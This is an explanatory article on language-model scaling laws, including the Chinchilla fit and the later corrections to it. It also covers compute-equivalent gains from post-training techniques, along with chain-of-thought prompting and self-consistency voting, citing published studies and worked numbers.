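# Chain-of-thought, synthetic data and mixture-of-experts: capability gains that scaling laws alone do not predict

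## Scaling laws and what they hold fixed

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a language model will predict text from the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. Most later work builds on the laws in two papers: Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), written mostly at OpenAI, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind. AI companies use such formulas to decide how large a model to build and how long to train it. Mixture-of-experts architectures, synthetic training data and chain-of-thought reasoning have also made models more capable, but the formulas contain too few variables to account for these techniques.

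### Tokens, parameters, loss and FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the collection of web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used, words averaged 1.4 tokens each. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions that use stored numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters.

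Pre-training gives the parameters most of their useful values. A training program feeds the model text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Later stages teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length, but the classic scaling laws cover only pre-training.

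Scaling laws predict a model's loss, the average error of its next-token predictions. The loss on a single token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty in the right token gives zero.

Training compute comes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. There is a handy rule for estimating it:

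C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. The rule leaves out some smaller operations, but when Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, the full counts were within about 10 percent of 6ND.

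### The Chinchilla formula with numbers in it

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula is known as Chinchilla, after the large model the researchers then trained to test their conclusions. L is the predicted loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. The other five symbols are constants that have to be estimated by fitting the formula to data, since nobody can derive them in advance. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

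The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With these values, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

If compute grows tenfold and is split evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, this lowers the penalties to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent.

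These constants later turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, partly by reading losses from the colours of the dots, and fitted the same formula again. They traced the errors partly to the original paper's rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, a small change that matters because the number raised to that power is in the hundreds of billions. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team confirmed.

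| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The corrected constants barely change the predicted losses, but they do change the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that, for a compute budget the size of Chinchilla's, the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla and is in line with the Chinchilla paper's two other estimation methods.

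The corrected constants also change how much compute a given improvement takes. If the budget is always split optimally between N and D, the formula reduces to L = E + K/C^κ, where C is compute, K is another constant and κ = αβ/(α + β). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the derivation. Returns diminish steeply with either set of constants. Halving the part of the loss above E takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants, where κ is about 0.15, and about 50 times with the corrected ones, where κ is about 0.18.

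### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had found two years earlier that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, provided that neither of the other two is limiting the model. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given amount always multiplies the loss by the same factor. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, mattered little by comparison. The two teams broadly agreed on these findings but disagreed about how to spend a growing compute budget, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, close to C^0.5. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's exponents call for a model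 about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the text, while Hoffmann's call for roughly 3.2 times of each.

Chinchilla was the test. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had seen 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same training compute on a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it did better nearly everywhere, scoring 67.6 percent against 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. (How much compute the better proportions save depends on the budget, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for it.)

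The two studies disagree mostly because they counted parameters differently. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) point out that the earlier study left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. That table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but often not of the small models in the 2020 study, which ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the earlier study's counting method and model sizes, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 that the earlier study reported.

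Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same question with over 900 real training runs. They reproduced the older setup and got an exponent of about 0.84 on one dataset (the older result was 0.88 before a correction for batch size), then changed one thing at a time. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the program makes smaller adjustments, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50. The schedule by which the adjustments shrink towards the end of training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected of causing the discrepancy, had little effect on the exponent.

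The Chinchilla proportions have held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter under every interpretation. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train smaller models on far more text.

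The formula is less reliable for long extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then found many other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training run in the data, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, but Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example in which two nearly optimal fits still differed by a factor of about 75.

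The form of the equation may be slightly off as well. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that it errs by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data, because adding the two penalties assumes that size and data do not interact. They raise the sum to a fitted power, which restores an interaction that the 2020 formula had. This cut the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on their own grid of models, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on a second, public grid.

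No accepted theory settles such questions. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law, much as Kaplan and colleagues had said five years earlier. Scaling laws are curves fitted to data and should be trusted as much as other fitted curves.

### What the formula leaves out

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, not which tasks it can do. A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 doesn't show whether the larger model can prove a theorem or fix a bug that defeated the smaller one. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Researchers disagree about how closely loss tracks ability, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do depend on the answer.

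The constants in these laws also depend on the setup in which they were measured. Kaplan and colleagues say some of their values depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. The architecture matters too. Both laws describe the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. When Kaplan and colleagues trained an older design, the LSTM, on the same text, the LSTM matched the transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so LSTMs need a separate curve.

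Scaling laws also hold the type of text fixed. Chinchilla needs 0.667 bits per byte to encode a sample of web pages but only 0.337 for a sample of computer code, because code is more predictable. A scaling law fitted to models trained and tested on code would therefore have different constants. The advice about how to scale N and D depends less on the text. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web dataset and on code, they found in both cases that N and D should still grow at nearly the same rate.

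The formula also leaves out the training method. Porian and colleagues note in a footnote that L(N, D) would ideally be the loss of the best possible architecture of size N, trained by the best possible method on D tokens. In practice, researchers try one configuration for each N and D, chosen carefully from what is already known. A better method gives a lower loss at the same N and D. With Chinchilla, for example, changing the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters) lowered the loss, though the equation has no symbol for the optimiser.

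Simple scaling means adding parameters, data and compute while keeping the architecture, the kind of data, the training method and the way of answering the same. A fitted scaling law applies directly under these conditions. Each of the three techniques changes a different one of them.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model separates the number of parameters from the compute per token. In the models behind the Chinchilla law, every token passes through essentially the whole network, so a single parameter count, N, can appear in both the compute rule and the loss formula. In an MoE model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". Training compute then scales with the active parameters, those used for a given token, while the total can be many times larger. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion active parameters and 700 billion in total, trained on 1.4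 trillion tokens, the formula with its original constants predicts a loss of 1.94 if N means the active parameters and 1.89 if it means the total, and it does not specify which to use. Lu prefers to keep the law as it is and to treat sparse designs as ways of doing the work that the law counts with less compute. This reading is tidy, but it moves the whole gain into an efficiency term that the law cannot predict.

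Synthetic data, meaning training text that a program or a model produces, changes what the model being trained learns from each token. D only counts tokens, so one from a worked proof adds as much to it as one from a page of advertising. The fitted B and β reflect the mixture the researchers used. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the quality was high. If generated exercises replace half of the original mixture, the old constants no longer describe the run, and the model may improve at mathematics without much change in its loss on ordinary web text.

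Chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, increases the compute spent on an answer without requiring any change to pre-training. Producing a token takes about 2N FLOP, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for a model of Chinchilla's size. An answer of ten tokens therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, and the same answer after a thousand tokens of working takes about a hundred times as much. The model may then solve a problem it failed before, even though N, D and the predicted loss of 1.94 are unchanged.

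## Measuring a new technique as equivalent compute

New techniques improve different things, which makes them hard to compare. One might add eight points on a mathematics test while another lowers the loss by 0.05. Researchers often convert such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, by estimating how many times more training compute the old method would need to do equally well.

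### The definition, with invented numbers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain of a new method A′ over an old method A. The gain is f(C) if A′ trained with compute C/f(C) matches A trained with compute C. A method that needs a tenth of the compute therefore has a gain of 10. The gain can vary with C, so a published figure like "10×" is the value of f at one level of compute.

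Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 on some test, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A new technique also adds 10 points at every level of compute. With the technique, the 10²⁴ model scores 50, which would otherwise take 10²⁵ FLOP, so the technique is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

When the score rises in a straight line like this, the gain is 10^(Δ/b), where Δ is the number of points the technique adds and b is the number that ten times the compute adds. The result depends heavily on b. If tenfold compute added only 5 points, the same 10-point improvement would count as a gain of 100, and if it added 2 points, as a gain of 100,000. A large gain can mean the technique is very good or that scores on the test barely rise with compute.

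Effective compute is the training compute used multiplied by the gain. The improved model in the example used 10²⁴ FLOP, so its tenfold gain gives it an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters can put this number into a scaling law in place of C, the actual training compute. This usually assumes that the technique shifts the scaling curve sideways without changing its slope, as *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes.

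### Four cases behind one number

A gain of 10 can describe different situations. The simplest is a constant multiplier, as in the example above. The two lines are parallel, so an experiment at any one scale can measure the gain, and it will still be 10 when the training run is a thousand times larger.

The gain can also grow with compute, in which case the technique is called scale-dependent. Suppose the technique again lifts the 10²⁴ model from 40 to 50, but each further tenfold increase adds 15 points instead of 10. Then f is about 5 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 10 at 10²⁵ and 22 at 10²⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a more extreme illustration, in which the gain rises from 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 1,000 at 10²⁵. Small experiments can miss such a technique. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) includes in its "compute-dependent" class techniques that make a model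 worse at baseline compute but much better at higher compute.

Other gains require more inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer. Suppose a model of Chinchilla's size gets a gain of 10 from a thousand tokens of working per answer. This saves the developer about 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of additional training, but each answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more than a ten-token answer from the larger model that would otherwise be needed. The extra inference compute cancels the training saving after just under 40 billion answers, which a service giving a hundred million answers a day would reach in a little over a year. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues more generally that developers can spread training compute over all later use, while inference costs eventually become too high for the model to be useful.

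A gain of this kind means little unless the inference budget is reported with it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that sampling a thousand times as many candidate programs from AlphaCode, a coding system, improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold. The gain would change with the number of samples. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is an unsatisfactory metric if performance keeps rising with spending, and that reporting the marginal return can help.

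Finally, some results are beyond any feasible amount of simple scaling. A language model without tools cannot open a web page, however long its developer trains it. In other cases, the equivalent training run is conceivable but nobody could carry it out. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning training gave a gain equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. It warns that a very large gain can imply a "purely fictional" training run, because there is not enough text for it. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but it would probably change the scaling curve too.

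An efficiency figure cannot show whether a technique has raised the best achievable score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which reaching 50 percent takes less compute every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 percent. A technique that raised the best score to 90 percent would matter more, but it would have no defined compute-equivalent gain at that level, because no amount of compute could reach 90 percent without it.

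### Davidson and colleagues' survey

The measure comes from the December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, though others had already compared methods by the compute they needed. The survey sorts "post-training enhancements", which are ways to improve a model after its main training run, into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work over many steps), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short additional round of training). The table has one example of each.

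| Kind | Example | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other programs | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has a model try, test and revise many solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
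| Choosing among answers | A fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives the gains as 5 to 20 times the compute, but later gives the typical range as 5 to 30. The 1 percent figure excludes inference and human labour. One of the techniques that used the least compute for fine-tuning, at 0.001 percent, relied on people labelling 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

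The team relied on published papers and ran no experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Where a paper had results for at least three model sizes, they could fit a line and estimate the gain from it. They generally kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark. This gives the tightest bound if the true gain is constant and the data are clean, but with noisy data it tends to select comparisons that overstate the gain.

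The figure for chain of thought shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In Google's PaLM models, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter version's scores on some mathematics tests by more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one used about 9 times as much training compute. But it had only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. Google had therefore used the extra compute inefficiently, which made chain of thought look stronger relative to scaling.

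To address this problem, Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate from newer models, which they expected to be less undertrained. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05. The new tests were also less mathematical, so undertraining may not explain the whole drop from 9. Davidson and colleagues say they lack high confidence in any single estimate but find the set informative as a whole. The set seems to support the claim that cheap techniques can be worth several times the training compute, but the individual estimates are too unreliable to rank the techniques.

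The definition is also ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues take a model trained with the technique and compute C, find the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it, and report C′/C. This ratio equals f(C) when the multiplier is constant. For the steeper line in the invented example, the ratio is 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP, while f(10²⁴) is about 5. Either definition is legitimate, but figures calculated under different definitions aren't comparable.

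### What happens when techniques combine

To estimate how total gains had grown over time, Lifland, Becker and Campos assumed in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that techniques overlap, so their combined gain is less than the product of their individual gains. Within each of the five categories, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. For example, they assigned a gain of 26 to worked examples in the prompt and 3 to chain of thought. With an exponent of 0.5, the combined gain was 45, whereas multiplying the two directly would give 78.

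They then ranked the five category totals from largest to smallest and combined them like this:

G = G₀ × G₁^0.6 × G₂^0.36 × G₃^0.216 × G₄^0.13

The formula raises each category's total to an exponent and multiplies the results, with each exponent 0.6 times the one before. The latest totals, which run to late 2023, are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula gives a total gain of about 45,000, while multiplying the totals directly would give about 860 million.

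The 0.6 is a judgement, as are the exponents within categories. With it, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. Values from 0.3 to 0.8, all of which Lifland and colleagues considered defensible, give anything from about 4-fold to 40-fold. They had hardly any evidence on combinations, and one of the few cases they found went against their assumption. On a set of questions that take several steps to answer, LATS had an estimated gain of 400 and a simpler scaffold called ReAct a gain of 4, and together they reached about 1,800, slightly more than the product. These numbers are extrapolations from the scores of two models, so they don't settle much either. (Later controlled experiments on changes to architecture and training found combined gains well below the product.)

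Total gains may also have a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues think it is practically impossible for any set of enhancements to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. They recommend that future work track raw performance instead, particularly over long periods, because the compute-equivalent gain is so hard to interpret.

### Where the measure misleads

One difficulty is estimating equivalent compute when benchmark scores are near their ceiling. A straight line makes no sense close to 100 percent, so Epoch AI estimates equivalent compute from an S-shaped curve fitted to scores and training compute. This is better, but near the top the estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes in score. If ten times the compute triples the odds of a correct answer, going from 50 to 60 percent takes about 2.3 times the compute, and going from 89 to 99 percent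 takes about 190 times. At 98 percent, one more point takes more than four times the compute, so a few badly written questions could change the estimate severalfold. If the old method levels off below the new method's score, the gain is undefined.

The same problem occurs in the middle of the scale when baseline scores barely rise with compute. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers. Compared directly with the largest PaLM on MATH, a set of competition problems, its gain is equivalent to more than 67 times the compute. When Davidson and colleagues instead fitted a line to the PaLM scores, they estimated 1,700 times, or 1.2 million times if Minerva generated many answers and the most common one was used. On a set of easier mathematics problems, the corresponding estimates were 5 and 6 times. The team called some of these estimates implausibly high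 and suspected that a straight line was the wrong fit.

Gains on one task need separate treatment, because more pre-training usually helps with many tasks at once. Toolformer's gain is over 20 on factual questions and over 7 on general question answering, but it shows no significant improvement in translation. Treating it as a model trained with twenty times the compute would therefore be wrong for most uses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, has a gain of over 3,900 when people judge how well it follows them, which is what its training optimised. It has no gain on many other language tests. Researchers also choose which benchmarks to publish. Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for narrow gains by scaling them down towards an "average task". They reduced a web-browsing model's gain from 20 to 8 because it seemed useful for about two of their five main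 task types. This correction is crude, and the gain on a particular ability is more useful than any average for forecasting that ability.

The training compute count can also leave out a model used as a teacher. The last row of the table describes Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its gain of about 10 counts only Orca's own training, roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 240 times as much. Leaving that out is reasonable for a developer who already has access to GPT-4, since that compute is used whether or not Orca is trained, but it is misleading in a forecast of the most capable models, which have no stronger teacher. As Epoch AI points out, if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute but won't let another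 run of 10²⁵ FLOP go beyond them.

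## What chain-of-thought prompting does and where it helps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its working by changing only the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the example, a model that answers at once gives 27. When the prompt includes a worked solution to another problem, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

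### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

Shortly before, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". In the training text for 29 + 57, 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and the answer, 86, comes last. The team fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while models trained on answers alone failed even at a billion parameters. The larger scratchpad models could also do some sums with nine- or ten-digit numbers, longer than any in their training.

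An experiment by Nye and colleagues suggests that intermediate steps help mainly when the model writes them out while answering. Worked sums contain more information than bare answers, so the models could also have learned more from them during training. To check this, the researchers trained a scratchpad model further to answer directly, and it had no significant advantage over a model trained only on bare answers.

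The scratchpad also needed enough training examples to help. In one test, a model had to predict the output of real Python programs. After fine-tuning on 374 programming problems, it solved 5 percent of the test problems when it first wrote a line-by-line record of the program's run, and 10 percent when it answered directly. After the researchers added 17,000 programs written by a language model to the training data, it solved 17 percent with the record and 5 percent without.

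Most of these results required fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues used only a prompt. They wrote eight short word problems with solutions in ordinary sentences and put them before each test question. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, most of them in several sizes. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that usually take several steps. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of these models solved.

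| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers alone | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 422 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
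| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Codex | Not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Models below 10 billion parameters did slightly worse with chain-of-thought prompting because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues found that the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, but this threshold is rough. PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score, while LaMDA, at more than twice the size, gained only 8 points, so size can't be the only factor. With eight examples in a prompt, PaLM beat the previous best result on GSM8K, which was 55 percent and came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

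To see what the largest PaLM did better, the team read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter version. The smaller model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the largest converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

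Chain-of-thought prompting helps little on problems that take only one step. On the single-operation problems in MAWPS, another collection of word problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1 percent with or without it. On MultiArith, the collection's multi-step problems, the model's score rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent with the prompting.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model's response back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. With one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, this raised the MultiArith score from 17.7 to 78.7 percent and the GSM8K score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0 and 48.7 percent, but someone has to write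 them, and they have to suit the task. With worked examples from a commonsense test, the MultiArith score was only 27.0 percent.

The wording of the added sentence matters a good deal. On MultiArith, adding only "Let's think" gave 57.5 percent accuracy. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 percent, about the same as adding nothing, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 percent. The added sentence therefore works only if it gets the model to write out reasoning.

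### What the control experiments rule out

Wei and colleagues tested three of the possible reasons why written steps help by changing the examples in the prompt. The scores below are for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on GSM8K. It solved 6.5 percent of the problems without steps and 14.3 percent with them.

On these problems, a chain of thought does more than produce an equation to work out. With examples that contained the equation and no sentences, LaMDA scored 5.4 percent. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25 percent more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. (By coincidence this equals 9, the right answer, but the model worked it out as 6.) When it wrote sentences, it found 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. The equation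 accounts for most of the gain on simpler problems, such as the word problems in ASDiv, where LaMDA scored 40.1 percent without steps, 45.9 with the equation alone and 46.6 with full steps.

Writing out steps also gives the model more computation, which might explain the gain. To test this, the team replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. LaMDA scored 6.4 percent, so extra tokens without content did not help. The test is limited because a full chain of thought is usually longer than its equation, so the dots provided less additional computation, and nobody had trained LaMDA to use them. It rules out the possibility that any filler is enough for an ordinary model, but extra computation may still be necessary for the gain.

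The worked steps have to come before the answer, so that the model can use them to produce it. LaMDA scored 6.1 percent when the steps came after the answer. If worked solutions only helped the model draw on relevant knowledge from its training, they should have helped in that order too.

The style of the steps matters less than their position. LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent with solutions that two other members of the team wrote for the eight examples, and 11.1 percent with a deliberately terse version. Some other tasks were more sensitive to who wrote the examples. On a task where the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone, scores ranged from 71 to nearly 100 percent.

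### Taking a vote among many chains

A model can write a different chain of thought each time it answers the same question if each token is sampled from the model's probabilities instead of always being the likeliest one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) improved accuracy by sampling 40 chains per question and taking the most common final answer, ignoring the steps. For example, if five chains end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the method returns 18.

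Voting works when mistaken chains reach many different answers, so that the correct answer is still the most common. Suppose a single chain has a 40 percent chance of reaching the right answer and a 10 percent chance of reaching each of six wrong ones. Out of 40 chains, about 16 will give the right answer and about 4 will give each wrong one. The vote is right about 99 percent of the time, even though most chains are wrong.

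The method raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent and Codex's from 60.1 to 78.0. UL2, a much weaker model, went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, PaLM gained less than two points. Sampling forty chains takes about forty times as much inference compute as sampling one. The method also requires answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

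The same arithmetic can make voting harmful when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each chain has a 30 percent chance of being right and a 40 percent chance of reaching one particular wrong answer, with the rest scattered, a vote among 40 chains is right only about 22 percent of the time. With 400 chains, it is right less than 1 percent of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on hard science problems, where more samples reinforce a wrong majority. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that with newer models the gains from voting level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. These models already solve many of the older test problems in one attempt, which leaves few errors for voting to correct.

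Models that reason at length seem especially likely to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, over nearly 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement among such a model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. Giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident in did not solve the problem, as none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests.

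### Large gains in mathematics and logic, small ones elsewhere

By 2024, researchers were using chain of thought for nearly every kind of task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined where it helped. Of all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, 110 compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

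Published experiments might favour tasks where a method works, so the team also ran their own, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the competition problems in MATH, but scores changed little or not at all on questions about everyday situations, language understanding or reading. Kojima and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022, when their added sentence lowered the score on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

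The exam-style test MMLU mixes both kinds of question. Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response, and these accounted for as much as 95 percent of the total gain on MMLU. The sorting is a little circular, because a model that writes steps has more opportunity to write an equals sign, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

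The exceptions included StrategyQA, where answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pear would sink in water, requires several facts. On this test, 10 of the 14 models did significantly better with steps. Some models also improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Both tests require several steps of reasoning by design, so these gains fit the idea that steps help when intermediate results are worth keeping track of.

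In another experiment, Sprague and colleagues tested which part of the work the steps improve. They had models turn each mathematics or logic problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. Most of the gain usually came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one, and in most settings software carried out the plan better than the model did. Chain of thought is thus partly a substitute for a calculator or logic program, but it is more general because nobody has to connect the right tool.

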